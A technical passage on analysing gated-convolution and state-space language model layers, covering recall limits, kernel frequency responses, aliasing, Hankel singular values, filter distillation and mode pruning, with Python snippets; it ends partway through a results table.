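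An arithmetic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that computes a polynomial. Arora and colleagues prove that BaseConv can reproduce any arithmetic circuit of size s and depth Δ with about s·Δ parameters and Δ layers, up to logarithmic factors. BaseConv and Hyena can also simulate each other with only a constant factor more parameters. A gated model with fixed filters can therefore compute any particular polynomial, including one that performs recall, but it may need many parameters or layers to do so.

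To measure the resources gated convolutions need for recall, Arora and colleagues made the task harder. Earlier tests use a small vocabulary and require one answer, at the end of the sequence. In their version, multi-query associative recall, the model receives a sequence such as A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and must then give the values for several keys at different positions. They trained two-layer models with a vocabulary of 8,192 and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with 64 channels. The gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when they had at least as many channels as the sequence had tokens.

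Arora and colleagues say that their theory also shows this growth with length, and cite their theorem on fixed filters. As stated, though, the theorem is an upper bound. It shows that a BaseConv model can solve the task with a number of layers that grows as a power of the logarithm of the length, and a number of parameters roughly proportional to the length. It does not prove that a two-layer model needs a width equal to the length, so the evidence for that claim is experimental.

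They suggest that trained models learn approximate solutions that cover only some distances between a query and its key. A filter that is 1 at a single lag and 0 elsewhere lets a channel compare the current token with the token at that distance. Longer sequences need more channels to cover every distance this way, which would fit the experiment. The flat filter in the induction example works at all distances, but the number of channels it needs grows with the vocabulary. Attention avoids both problems because it computes its pattern from the text. When Arora and colleagues gave BaseConv filters that depended on the input, with spikes at the distances where keys matched, the width it needed was nearly constant.

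The weakness shows up in real text. Arora and colleagues looked at tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training. These were 6.4% of tokens in the Pile but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and gated convolutions. At about 360 million parameters, the perplexities were:

| Model | All tokens | Tokens that need recall |
|---|---|---|
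| Long convolution, no gates | 13.13 | 13.27 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 |
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 |

Gating removes most of the gap on recall tokens, but Hyena's perplexity on them is still about twice that of attention. Scaling up did not close the gap, since a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on these tokens, while an attention model with 70 million had 2.41. Poli and colleagues had found that Hyena roughly matched a transformer on the Pile, with perplexities of 9.2 and 9.1 for models of 355 million parameters. The results probably disagree in part because Arora and colleagues compared Hyena with a stronger transformer, which had rotary position embeddings and gated feed-forward layers.

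Adding a few attention layers fixes the problem. BaseConv with three attention layers reached an overall perplexity of 8.59, lower than that of the pure attention model. Akyürek and colleagues also found that convolutional models did especially poorly at learning regular languages from examples in the text. Adding n-gram heads to various architectures lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. These heads look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current context.

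### What lies between the operators

The polynomial describes one operator exactly, but a language model has other parts between its operators. H3 models alternate their gated layers with MLPs and apply layer normalisation before each one. The MLPs are generally not polynomials, and layer normalisation breaks the expansion for the reasons given earlier. An analyst could train a model without MLPs, but the normalisation would still need a replacement. *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* reports that Hyena models do not need MLPs if extra Hyena operators or heads replace the lost layers and compute, though the post gives no figures.

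Even without these parts, the number of terms grows quickly with depth. Let F₁ and F₂ be order-2 operators in a residual stack. F₂ takes its input in three places, as q, k and v, and each can receive either u or F₁(u), so the second layer contributes 2³ = 8 terms, of degree 3 to 9. The two-layer model has 10 terms, compared with 4 paths in a linear stack. A third layer raises the total to 1,010 terms and a fourth to about 1.03 billion, compared with 8 and 16 paths in the linear stack. The 153-million-parameter Hyena model has 18 layers, so its polynomial would have degree up to 3¹⁸, or about 387 million.

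With two layers, the full list is still short enough to study. In one of the eight terms, F₁ supplies only the k signal of F₂, so the first layer changes which positions the second layer draws from. Frozen attention patterns leave this effect out, and Elhage and colleagues had to expand the attention scores separately to find it in transformers. In a gated convolution it is an ordinary term of the polynomial, and its weight can be computed from the filters and projections.

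## Reading a kernel: impulse response, decay rates and frequency response

Path sums and gated polynomials take their weights from the layers' kernels. In a deep model these expansions grow too long to read, but the kernels remain small enough to study. In an S4D model, each kernel is a sum of a few dozen modes. Each mode is a damped oscillation, which engineers describe with a few standard numbers that are easy to compute from its eigenvalue and residue. These numbers are reliable for a single mode, but they can be misleading when an analyst applies them to a whole kernel or overlooks what signal the kernel is filtering.

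### One damped oscillation

Write the eigenvalue λ as a size |λ| and an angle θ. If the residue r has the angle φ, the mode and its complex conjugate together add

```
2·|r|·|λ|^n·cos(θ·n + φ)
```

to the weight at lag n. Take |λ| = 0.95, θ = 0.2 radians per step, and residues that make the kernel 0.95^n·cos(0.2n). The weights start at 1, cross zero between lags 7 and 8, reach −0.46 at lag 14 and come back up to 0.21 around lag 30.

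The time constant is the lag at which |λ|^n has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. It equals −1/ln|λ|, which is 19.5 steps at |λ| = 0.95. Smith (2007), in *Time Constant of One Pole*, derives the approximation 1/(1−|λ|) by keeping the first two terms of the exponential's Taylor series. This gives 20 steps at |λ| = 0.95, which is close enough, but it is poor for fast modes. At |λ| = 0.5 it gives 2 steps, while the true value is 1.44.

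The period is 2π/θ, or 31.4 steps. This mode therefore shrinks to 37% before it finishes two thirds of a cycle, and in a plot it looks more like a dip than a vibration. Puckette (2006), in *Impulse responses of recirculating filters*, counts how many cycles fit into the time constant. Ringing is visible only if at least one or two cycles fit. With the same |λ| and an angle of 2 radians, the period is about 3 steps and six cycles fit.

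### Frequency response

Feed a fixed kernel the oscillation e^(iωt), where ω is a frequency in radians per step. Each past input differs from the current one only by a factor e^(−iωn), so the output is

```
y[t] = sum over n of  k[n]·e^(iω(t−n)) = H(ω)·e^(iωt)
H(ω) = sum over n of  k[n]·e^(−iωn)
```

The output is the same oscillation multiplied by the complex number H(ω). Its size is the gain and its angle is the phase shift. For a sum of modes, each term is a geometric series, which gives the formula in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*:

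```
H(ω) = sum over n of  r_n / (1 − λ_n·e^(−iω))
```

The sum runs over both members of every conjugate pair. A D term adds a constant.

*State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (Parnichkun, Massaroli et al., 2024) uses the more general transfer function, which replaces e^(iω) with any complex number z. This function is infinite at z = λ, which is why eigenvalues are also called poles. The paper indexes the recurrence so that the state affects the output one step later, which makes a mode r/(z − λ). At z = e^(iω), this differs from the formula above by a factor of e^(−iω), which doesn't change the gain.

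For one mode, the denominator is smallest at ω = θ, where it equals 1 − |λ|. The peak gain is therefore |r|/(1−|λ|), or 20 for |λ| = 0.95 and a residue of 1. At a distance δ from the peak, the squared magnitude of the denominator is (1−|λ|)² + 4|λ|·sin²(δ/2), which is twice its minimum when δ is about 1 − |λ|. The mode therefore keeps at least half its peak power over a band about 2(1−|λ|) wide. In the example, this band runs from 0.15 to 0.25 radians per step. Puckette gives the bandwidth as about 1 − |λ|, which appears to be the half-width, from the centre to one edge.

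| Quantity | Formula | Example: 0.95, 0.2 radians, residue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant | −1/ln\|λ\| | 19.5 steps |
| Period | 2π/θ | 31.4 steps |
| Peak gain | \|r\|/(1−\|λ\|) | 20 |
| Bandwidth | about 2(1−\|λ\|) | 0.1 radians per step |

These figures are for one complex mode. The real kernel 0.95^n·cos(0.2n) is the sum of two modes, each with a residue of 1/2, so its gain at 0.2 radians is about 10.

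A mode takes time to reach its peak gain. After t steps of a steady oscillation at the mode's frequency, it has reached the fraction 1 − |λ|^t of that peak, which is 64% after 20 steps in the example. A mode with a time constant of 2,000 steps reaches at most 40% of its peak gain if the model only processes sequences of 1,024 steps. Parnichkun and colleagues give a closed form for the part of the response that comes from lags beyond a cut-off L. Subtracting it multiplies each mode's term by 1 − λ^L·e^(−iωL). The resulting truncated response is the relevant one for a model trained on sequences of length L.

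The fast Fourier transform of an extracted kernel gives the truncated response directly. It is the only option for a Hyena filter, which has no list of poles. The transform evaluates the response only at multiples of 2π/L, so a narrow peak midway between two of these points can look about a third too low. Padding the kernel with zeros to several times its length fixes this.

Frequency responses also simplify path expansion, because convolving two kernels multiplies their responses. In the earlier two-layer example, the layers' gains at frequency zero are 10 and 2, so the whole model, with its residual connections, has a gain of (1+10)(1+2) = 33.

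### Narrow bands and long memory

A slow mode has a time constant of about 1/(1−|λ|) and a bandwidth of about 2(1−|λ|), so their product is always about 2. A mode therefore can't have both a sharply defined frequency and a short memory.

Suppose a mode has to respond to an oscillation at 0.20 radians per step and ignore one at 0.22. Their phases drift apart by 0.02 radians per step. After 20 steps the difference is only 0.4 radians, so a mode with a time constant of 20 steps responds almost equally to both. After 500 steps the difference is 10 radians, more than one and a half cycles, and a mode with a time constant of 500 separates them easily. Likewise, if all of a kernel's weights lie within T lags, its frequency response cannot have features much narrower than 1/T.

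A kernel that reaches far back need not have a narrow frequency response. A kernel with a single weight of 1 at lag 1,000 has the response e^(−1000iω), whose gain is 1 at every frequency, so only the phase encodes the delay. An S4D model can approximate this kernel by summing many narrow-band modes that cancel everywhere except near lag 1,000.

### What the step size does

In an S4D model, Δ sets the time constant and the frequency together. The S4D-Lin initialisation has continuous-time modes with real part −1/2 and frequencies πn. Under zero-order hold, |λ| = exp(−Δ/2), so the time constant is 2/Δ steps, and mode n turns by πnΔ radians per step:

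| Δ | Time constant, all modes | Period of mode 1 | Period of mode 9 | Modes beyond π radians per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 222 steps | n above 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 200 steps | 200 steps | 22 steps | n above 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 steps | 20 steps | 2.2 steps | n above 10 |

Mode n always completes n cycles within a time constant. Changing Δ stretches or compresses the whole kernel along the lag axis. Models usually start with a different random Δ in each channel, often between 0.001 and 0.1, so that some channels have timescales that suit the data.

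*Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* criticises this coupling and demonstrates it with a delay task, in which a single SSM with non-decaying modes has to reproduce its input 1,000 steps late. With Δ = 2/1,000 = 0.002, every S4D-Lin mode completes a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps, so all the modes are in phase at that lag and add up to a spike. With Δ = 0.003, the pattern repeats every 667 steps, and the trained kernel could not form an isolated spike in the right place. The paper's proposition puts the kernel's largest weight at lag 1,000 when the output weights are equal, but the weight is at least as large at lag 0, where the modes are also in phase. The paper's initialisation, S4D-DFouT, sets the discrete eigenvalues directly, with evenly spaced angles and a separate damping parameter, so changing the decay does not change the frequencies.

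The trained value of Δ means little by itself. Nguyen, Goel and colleagues (2022) point out in *S4ND*, a version of S4 for images and video, that the discrete kernel depends only on the products ΔA and ΔB. Doubling Δ while halving A and B therefore gives exactly the same kernel. Since training usually adjusts all three, it is better to compute λ first and read the time constant from that.

The formula 2/Δ also assumes zero-order hold. Under the bilinear rule, high-frequency modes decay more slowly. At Δ = 0.1, the time constant increases from 20 steps to 60 for mode 9 and to about 490 for mode 31.

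### Aliasing

A kernel has one weight per step, so an oscillation that turns by more than π radians per step looks the same as a slower one. For example, turning by 1.1π in one direction ends at the same point as turning by 0.9π in the other. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* states in a lemma that modes with different continuous frequencies ω keep different discrete frequencies as long as |Δω|, the angle turned per step, is below π.

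S4D-Lin can break this condition at initialization. With a state size of 64, the model stores 32 modes, numbered 0 to 31. At Δ = 0.1, under zero-order hold, mode 11 turns by 1.1π radians per step, so it coincides with the conjugate of mode 9. Mode 19 coincides with the conjugate of mode 1, and mode 20 with mode 0. All the modes decay at the same rate, so only 11 of the 32 stored modes are distinct. The residues of coinciding modes add, and how their sum is split among them is arbitrary. Training can move the eigenvalues apart, but the analyst should reduce all angles to between −π and π and look for duplicates before interpreting the modes.

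The bilinear rule keeps every angle below π, which prevents aliasing but crowds the fast modes together near π.

Aliasing becomes visible when the sampling rate changes after training. Nguyen and colleagues double the resolution of the input and halve Δ, which should give the same continuous kernel on a finer grid. But a mode that aliased during training was useful at a false, lower frequency, and on the finer grid it oscillates at its true one. The kernel then contains a component that was absent during training. Nguyen and colleagues remove it by setting the output weights C_n of all modes above a cut-off frequency to zero. Without this step, accuracy at new resolutions fell by more than 20 percentage points in some tests. The rule printed in their paper masks the modes below the cut-off, which contradicts their description and must be a slip. They often had to set the cut-off lower than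 theory suggests, partly because a decaying mode covers a band of frequencies, some of which lie above the aliasing limit.

### Summary measures and what they hide

Because a model can have hundreds of kernels, analysts condense each response into a few numbers. Ravikumar and colleagues use the dominant frequency, any secondary peaks above 30% of the dominant peak, and the spectral entropy. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) object that a kernel can have one sharp peak while most of its energy lies elsewhere, so they use the spectral centroid and a low-to-high ratio instead. Truncated energy is a time-domain measure.

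| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant frequency | Frequency with the largest gain | Broad bands next to a sharp peak |
| Spectral entropy | −sum of P·log P, where P is each frequency's share of the energy | Which frequencies have the energy |
| Spectral centroid | Average frequency, weighted by gain | Separate peaks, which average to a frequency between them |
| Low-to-high ratio | Total gain in the bottom 10% of the spectrum over that in the top 40% | The middle half of the spectrum |
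| Truncated energy | Share of the squared weights in the first T lags | Long tails of small weights |

Entropies can be compared only between transforms of the same length. Padding a kernel to twice its length roughly doubles the number of frequency points and adds about ln 2 = 0.69 to the entropy, although the kernel is the same.

Truncated energy can be a very misleading measure of a kernel's memory. The kernel 0.5^n + 0.01·0.999^n has 97% of its energy in the first 20 lags, which suggests a short memory. But its weights sum to 12, and lags beyond the first 20 contribute 9.8 of that, so they produce over 80% of the response to a constant component of the input.

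Wu and colleagues call a kernel low-pass if its centroid is below about 0.16 cycles per token and high-pass if it is above 0.33, where the maximum is 0.5. They chose these limits by inspecting their models' kernels. Like Ravikumar and colleagues, they interpret low-pass kernels as long-range and high-pass kernels as short-range, but this does not follow mathematically. The kernel 0.8^n has a centroid of about 0.15, so it counts as low-pass, but its time constant is 4.5 steps. The kernel (−0.999)^n has a centroid of about 0.43, so it counts as high-pass, but its weight at lag 1,000 is still 0.37. Slow variation and long memory may well go together in their trained models, but the spectrum does not prove it. The time constants or a plot of the kernel would show directly whether they do.

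A more general objection is that all the frequency measures in the table use the gain and discard the phase. Reversing the order of the weights in any 4,096-weight kernel moves the weight on the current token to the most distant one, but the gain at every frequency stays the same, and so do all of those measures.

The filters before a gate also do not show which frequencies come out of it. In the models that Wu and colleagues study, each layer multiplies the outputs of a forward and a backward kernel. They argue that if both kernels are high-pass, the multiplication amplifies high frequencies and pushes the model further towards short-range dependencies. However, multiplying two oscillations produces their sum and difference frequencies. Two signals at 0.45 cycles per token give a difference of 0 and a sum of 0.9, which aliases to 0.1. Any two frequencies above a third of a cycle per token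 give products below a third. For example, a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 becomes constant when multiplied by itself.

### Poles, residues and the state

A list of time constants, sometimes called a decay spectrum, does not reliably show how far back a model looks, because it omits how much each mode contributes. Smith estimates the decay time of a filter with several poles from its slowest pole. This estimate is a fair guide to when the output finally dies away but a poor guide to how much of the output is slow. For example, a mode with a time constant of 2,000 steps and a residue of 0.0001 has a peak gain of only 0.2, compared with 2 for a mode with |λ| = 0.5 and a residue of 1.

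The useful measure of a mode is its peak gain, |r|/(1−|λ|), rather than its residue alone. In the truncated-energy example, a mode with a residue of only 0.01 dominated the response to constant inputs because 1 − |λ| was 0.001. Comparing residues between S4D channels is especially misleading, because discretisation multiplies B by about Δ when Δ is small. A channel with a Δ of 0.001 has residues about 100 times smaller than a channel with a Δ of 0.1 and the same B and C, yet its slow modes have nearly the same peak gain. Comparing C alone is also misleading because, as Gu and colleagues note, the kernel depends on B and C only through their product.

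Modes also interfere, as in the kernel 0.99^n − 0.98^n, which is the difference of two slow modes with time constants of about 100 and 50 steps. Each mode is largest at lag 0, but their difference is zero there, rises to a peak of about 0.25 near lag 69, and then decays. The kernel therefore gives no weight to the current input and the most weight to inputs about 70 steps back. Neither the time constants nor the modes' separate gains at frequency zero show this delay. Those gains are 100 and 50, so the kernel's gain there is 100 − 50 = 50.

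The cancellation gets worse as the two eigenvalues approach each other. The kernel 0.99^n − 0.989^n has two modes with residues of 1 and −1, but no weight larger than about 0.04. The same near-cancellation appeared between layers in the linear stack. Within one layer, it means that quite different residues can give almost the same kernel. Hankel singular values, which are computed from the kernel itself, are a better test for unnecessary modes.

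The individual numbers in the state are even less informative than the modes. Let M be any invertible matrix, and use M·x as the state in place of x. If A becomes MAM⁻¹, B becomes MB and C becomes CM⁻¹, the kernel does not change:

```
(C·M⁻¹)·(M·A·M⁻¹)^n·(M·B) = C·A^n·B
```

Parnichkun and colleagues prove that changing the state's coordinates leaves the coefficients of the transfer function unchanged, and conclude that infinitely many state-space models describe the same system. A dense model with 64 modes and a D term has 4,225 parameters, but 129 numbers determine its input-output behavior. Two training runs could therefore reach identical kernels with different states. If the rest of the network reads the state only through C, a finding such as "state 17 responds to opening brackets" is about one choice of coordinates. The choice would matter if a later part of the network applied a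 nonlinearity to the state entries themselves.

The transfer function, its poles and its residues are the same for every choice of M, so these are the parts one can compare between models. The order of the modes is arbitrary, however, so mode 7 in one run need not correspond to mode 7 in another. If a mode's residue is zero, its eigenvalue has no effect on the kernel, so testing the layer's outputs cannot reveal it.

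Fixing the state's coordinates in advance is one way to avoid this problem. In *HiPPO Zoo*, the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the recent past, so each coordinate is a known weighted sum of past inputs. S4 starts from matrices that produce such a state, but training can change them, and the coordinates then lose their original meaning.

### What the input contains

A kernel can only amplify frequencies that are present in its input. At each frequency, the output power is the input power times the square of the gain. Suppose a kernel has a gain of 20 at 0.2 radians per step and 2 at frequency zero. If the input has 1,000 times more power near zero than near 0.2, the output still has 10 times more power near zero, so the peak in the response contributes little.

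*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) describes two norms, each based on an assumption about the input that real signals rarely match. The H-infinity norm is the largest gain at any frequency, so it assumes the worst-case input. The H2 norm measures the output energy for white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. For a single-channel kernel, it is the square root of the sum of squared weights.

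Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, analyze how the input affects what a linear readout of a filtered sequence learns easily. For white inputs and long sequences, the readout needs the fewest examples to learn the frequencies with the highest gain. For other inputs, the relevant matrix is the layer's Toeplitz matrix multiplied by the square root of the input's covariance matrix, and this product need not be Toeplitz. A peak in H(ω) alone therefore does not identify what the model learns easily.

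They also measure which frequencies could help with a task by computing the covariance between each input position and each label, taking its Fourier transform along the sequence, and averaging the squared magnitudes over the labels. This separates frequencies that predict the answer from those that are merely strong in the input. The covariance only detects linear relationships, so if a task depends on whether two distant tokens match, it could be zero at every position even though the model relies on its long filters.

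For sound, a frequency has a physical meaning. At 16,000 samples per second, 0.2 radians per step is about 509 Hz. For text, each channel receives a learned number for every token, and there is no reason for these numbers to oscillate regularly. Ravikumar and colleagues convert the dominant frequency of a kernel trained on source code, 0.18 cycles per token, into a period of five to six tokens. The conversion is correct, but the period describes the kernel and does not show that code repeats every five or six tokens. Shuffling the input tokens would not move the peak in the kernel's frequency response.

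A text model's kernel is usually easier to interpret as a function of time than as a frequency response. If a channel marks commas, a slowly decaying positive kernel on that channel counts recent commas. A kernel that oscillates with a period of 12 tokens adds a comma that was just read and subtracts one from six tokens earlier. This might help the model estimate position within a clause, or the kernel might only be one of several modes that cancel. Frequency plots are more useful for data with a built-in period, such as protein-coding DNA, which is read in groups of three bases, or images fed in pixel by pixel, which repeat their layout at every row. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* bases its main interpretation on images and leaves text to future work.

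### An order of work

A good first step is to plot the kernel against lag, once on an ordinary scale and once with a logarithmic scale for the absolute weights. Long tails of small weights show up only on the second plot, where a single non-oscillating mode is a straight line whose slope gives its time constant. It also helps to include the sum of the weights, which is the gain at frequency zero.

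Then list the poles and residues. The following code takes the full set of modes, with conjugates included, and also computes the truncated response:

```python
import numpy as np

def read_modes(lam, r):
    size, angle = np.abs(lam), np.abs(np.angle(lam))
    with np.errstate(divide="ignore"):
        period = 2 * np.pi / angle         # infinite if no oscillation
    return np.stack([-1 / np.log(size),    # time constant
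                     period,
                     np.abs(r) / (1 - size),   # peak gain
                     2 * (1 - size)], axis=1)  # bandwidth

def response(lam, r, omega, L):
    q = lam[:, None] * np.exp(-1j * omega)
    return (r[:, None] * (1 - q**L) / (1 - q)).sum(axis=0)
```

`r` is the product of C and the discretised B, and `np.angle` returns angles between −π and π. It is better to sort the rows by peak gain than by time constant, and to treat neighbouring eigenvalues as a group. Any time constant much longer than the training sequences is poorly determined. Over 1,024 steps, modes with time constants of 10,000 and 100,000 steps both stay nearly flat, ending at 90% and 99% of their starting size.

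The third plot shows the gain, the absolute value of `response`, at frequencies from 0 to π, preferably with the power spectrum of the layer's input signal on the same axis.

The analyses above describe what the layer could do to a signal. Changing the kernel and measuring the loss on held-out data tests whether the model depends on it. The simplest change is to set all weights beyond some lag T to zero and repeat the measurement for several values of T. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* also shortens kernels, but it retrains the model each time, which tests whether the task needs long kernels. Cutting without retraining is needed to test whether the trained model uses its long kernels, because a model can depend on weights that a retrained version would not need.

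Cutting off a kernel's distant lags can raise the loss even if the model did not use the information in distant tokens. Removing a slow positive tail also shifts the average level of the signal that enters the GELU, which may disturb the later layers. Adding back the average contribution of the removed lags, computed over many sequences, controls for this.

One way to test a frequency band is to set the residues of its modes to zero, as Nguyen and colleagues do to prevent aliasing. This keeps the kernel causal, whereas deleting the band from the Fourier transform and transforming back generally puts part of the new kernel at negative lags. Zeroing residues is safe only if the deleted modes weren't cancelling the remaining ones. For example, deleting the 0.98^n mode from the kernel 0.99^n − 0.98^n doubles the gain at frequency zero and changes the weight on the current input from 0 to 1.

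Truncating one layer's kernel at a time can miss memory that several layers share, so it is worth truncating all the layers together as well. The whole model can then still reach further back than the cutoff lag T. For example, six layers that each keep only lags 0 to 31 can still carry information from 186 steps back.

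## Counting the modes a kernel uses

A list of poles and residues can overstate how many modes a kernel uses, because nearly equal modes act almost like a single mode and aliased modes coincide. A Hyena filter has no such list. Control theorists dealt with both problems in the 1960s and 1970s by building a matrix directly from the kernel's weights. This matrix determines the size of the smallest state that reproduces the kernel exactly, and the smallest error possible for each smaller state size.

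### The Hankel matrix

Put the weight k[i+j] in row i and column j, counting from 0:

```
k[0]  k[1]  k[2]  …
k[1]  k[2]  k[3]  …
k[2]  k[3]  k[4]  …
```

This is a Hankel matrix, meaning that each anti-diagonal repeats one value. If the input stops after step 0, multiplying the matrix by the past inputs gives every later output, because the output at step i is the sum over j of k[i+j]·u[−j].

In a state-space model, the past can affect the future only through the N numbers in the state. The matrix with entries k[i+j] = (C·A^i)·(A^j·B) is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows, so its rank is at most N. Conversely, by the Ho–Kalman theorem, if the rank is d, some model with a state size of d reproduces every kernel weight, and no smaller model does.

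The Laughing Hyena study by Massaroli and colleagues, the main application of this theorem to language models, keeps h[0] as a separate direct term and uses the state to produce h[1] onwards. Its matrix should therefore start at h[1], but the printed one starts at h[2]. For a filter that only delays its input by one step, the printed matrix is all zeros, so its rank is 0, but the delay needs a one-dimensional state.

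The rank counts a mode however little it contributes, so the singular values of the matrix are more useful. These are the Hankel singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. For the kernel 0.9^n + 0.91^n, the top-left 2×2 block is

```
2      1.81
1.81   1.6381
```

The 2×2 Hankel matrix of the kernel 0.9^n + 0.91^n has singular values of about 3.64 and 0.00003. Its rank is 2, but one mode is nearly enough to reproduce the kernel, since 2·0.905^n matches it with an error of at most 0.0016 at any lag.

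Such a small block makes the two modes look more alike than they are, because it covers only three lags and the modes differ more at later ones. The singular values of the infinite matrix are about 11.07 and 0.0084, the eigenvalues of the 2×2 matrix with entries 1/(1 − λ_i·λ_j). The second value is still less than a thousandth of the first, but this ratio is about 100 times larger than in the small block.

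### The best approximation with fewer modes

The Hankel matrix of any kernel with d modes has rank at most d. By a standard result in linear algebra, no matrix of rank d can be closer to the original kernel's Hankel matrix than σ_(d+1), where the distance is the largest singular value of the difference. Truncating the singular value decomposition achieves this distance, but the result is generally not a Hankel matrix and so does not correspond to any kernel. Adamyan, Arov and Krein proved in 1971 that a Hankel matrix can achieve the same distance, so some kernel with d modes has an error of exactly σ_(d+1).

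Massaroli and colleagues give the best error as σ_d, including in the conference version of their paper. This must be a slip, because they number the values from 1 and use σ_(d+1) in the discussion just before. In the example, their formula would give an error of 11.07 for the best single mode, which is no better than replacing the kernel with zeros. The correct value is 0.0084. For a fit with 16 modes, the best error is the 17th value.

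A trained filter has weights only up to some lag L−1. One way to handle the missing ones is to build an L×L matrix and fill the unknown entries with zeros. The infinite matrix is then this block surrounded by zeros, so the result on the best error still holds exactly. However, the singular values also reflect the modes needed to reproduce the cutoff. For example, a kernel that is 1 at every lag needs one mode, but cutting it off after 1,000 weights gives a matrix of rank 1,000, with singular values of about 637, 212, 127 and so on, in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5.

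The second way uses only a block of half the size, which contains no unknown weights. For the same flat kernel, the 500×500 block has one singular value of 500 and the rest are zero, which correctly gives one mode. But σ_(d+1) of a finite block is only a lower bound on the error, and can be far below it, as in the 2×2 example.

Massaroli and colleagues treat the filters as finite, which is reasonable because they find that trained filters typically decay to zero. When the filters do decay, the two methods nearly agree. They also claim in their appendix that cutting off a kernel with d modes leaves a transfer function of order d. This is true only at the L frequencies of a length-L Fourier transform, where S4's modified C accounts for the cut.

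The following code uses the half-size block and also builds a smaller recurrence:

```python
import numpy as np

def hankel(k):                        # uses only known weights
    i = np.arange((len(k) + 1) // 2)
    return k[np.add.outer(i, i)]

def shorten(k, d):                    # recurrence with state size d
    U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(hankel(k))
    O = U[:, :d] * np.sqrt(s[:d])     # rows approximate C·A^i
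    A = np.linalg.lstsq(O[:-1], O[1:], rcond=None)[0]
    B, C = np.sqrt(s[:d]) * Vt[:d, 0], O[0]
    return A, B, C, s
```

The eigenvalues of the returned A are the poles of the shortened kernel.

### Fitting the filters of trained language models

A Hyena model has to revisit the whole past for every token it generates, whereas a recurrence with d modes only updates d numbers. Massaroli and colleagues therefore replaced each long filter in trained models with a sum of modes, which they call distillation:

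```
ĥ[0] = h[0]
ĥ[t] = Re( sum over n = 1 … d of  R_n·λ_n^(t−1) )    for t ≥ 1
```

Gradient descent fits the poles λ_n and residues R_n by minimising the sum of squared errors over the filter's lags. No text passes through the model during the fit. The justification given is a bound: for inputs of limited energy, the largest output error is at most the square root of the summed squared filter errors times the square root of the input's energy. The gates, projections and short filters are unchanged, so each operator keeps its polynomial form.

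They applied this to every layer and channel of H3 models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, a Hyena model with 153 million, and a MultiHyena model of about the same size. Fewer than 8 modes were enough for H3, fewer than 32 for Hyena, and 16 for MultiHyena. The fitting error fell at roughly the number of modes that the Hankel singular values predicted, and this number differed between layers.

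H3's long filters were sums of modes to begin with. Massaroli and colleagues take Hyena's higher mode counts as evidence that filters generated by a small network are more expressive, which fits Hyena's much better recall at a length of 131,072. But the counts are too coarse for finer comparisons. Massaroli and colleagues report that MultiHyena's singular values decay more slowly than Hyena's, so MultiHyena should need more modes, yet 16 were enough for it and the figure for Hyena is only "less than 32".

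It is also unclear what counts as one mode. The main text describes d complex modes and takes the real part of their sum, which can give a Hankel rank of up to 2d. An appendix describes d/2 conjugate pairs, which give a rank of at most d. So 16 modes correspond to 32 singular values if the experiments follow the main text, or 16 if they follow the appendix.

Massaroli and colleagues did not force the fitted poles inside the unit circle, because they thought doing so could make the fit worse. Poles outside the circle give modes that grow with the lag, as in DSS, so an analyst should check the poles' magnitudes before using a distilled model on sequences longer than the fitted filter.

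With 16 modes, the distilled MultiHyena's output scores stayed very close to the original's. The relative errors were below 1% up to the 99.99th percentile of the output distribution, and the largest errors were on scores close to zero. The benchmark accuracies, in percent, also barely changed at 16 modes, but some collapsed at 8:

| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
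| Guessing | about 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| MultiHyena | 43.2 | 52.7 | 64.6 | 34.1 | 29.0 |
| 16 modes | 43.1 | 52.6 | 64.7 | 34.1 | 28.9 |
| 8 modes | 0.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| 4 modes | 0.0 | 49.6 | 53.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, so the right word has to outscore every other word in the vocabulary. The other four tasks offer two or four answers, so even a badly damaged model gets some right by guessing. The original model was already near chance on Winogrande and OpenbookQA, so its scores there had little room to fall. On PIQA, the score fell almost to chance at 8 modes. The drop to 0.0 on LAMBADA is therefore less of an outlier than it looks, though Massaroli and colleagues do not explain it.

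"Laughing Hyena Distillery" also reports that filters correspond to high-dimensional state-space models at the start of training and gradually become lower-dimensional. The paper gives no mode counts for the untrained filters, so it is hard to say how large the change is. The observation led the researchers to share filters across channels in MultiHyena, because they suspected that separate filters for every channel were underused.

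### Scoring modes one at a time

A cheaper approach for S4D and S5 models is to keep the trained modes and delete the least important ones. Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, score each mode by its squared H-infinity norm, which is the square of its peak gain:

```
score_i = ‖C_i‖²·‖B_i‖² / (1 − |λ_i|)²
```

Here B_i is the discretised input weight, and both B_i and C_i are vectors when channels share a state. To compare modes from different layers, the method sorts each layer's scores from largest to smallest and divides each score by the sum of itself and all larger ones. Scores of 100, 10 and 1 become 1, 0.091 and 0.009, and so do scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in a layer with lower gain. The top mode in every layer gets a 1, so the method never deletes a whole layer's state.

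They tested the method, called LAST, on ten tasks without retraining. In S5 models, deleting 33% of the modes on average cost 0.52 percentage points of accuracy, while deleting the same number at random cost 29.5. In S4D models they could delete 25% for a loss of 0.32 points. Normalising the scores mattered most on the two tasks that involve tracing paths in images:

| S5 task | Modes deleted | Full model | LAST | Same share in every layer | No normalisation |
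|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 88.88 | 88.52 | 82.49 | 88.56 |
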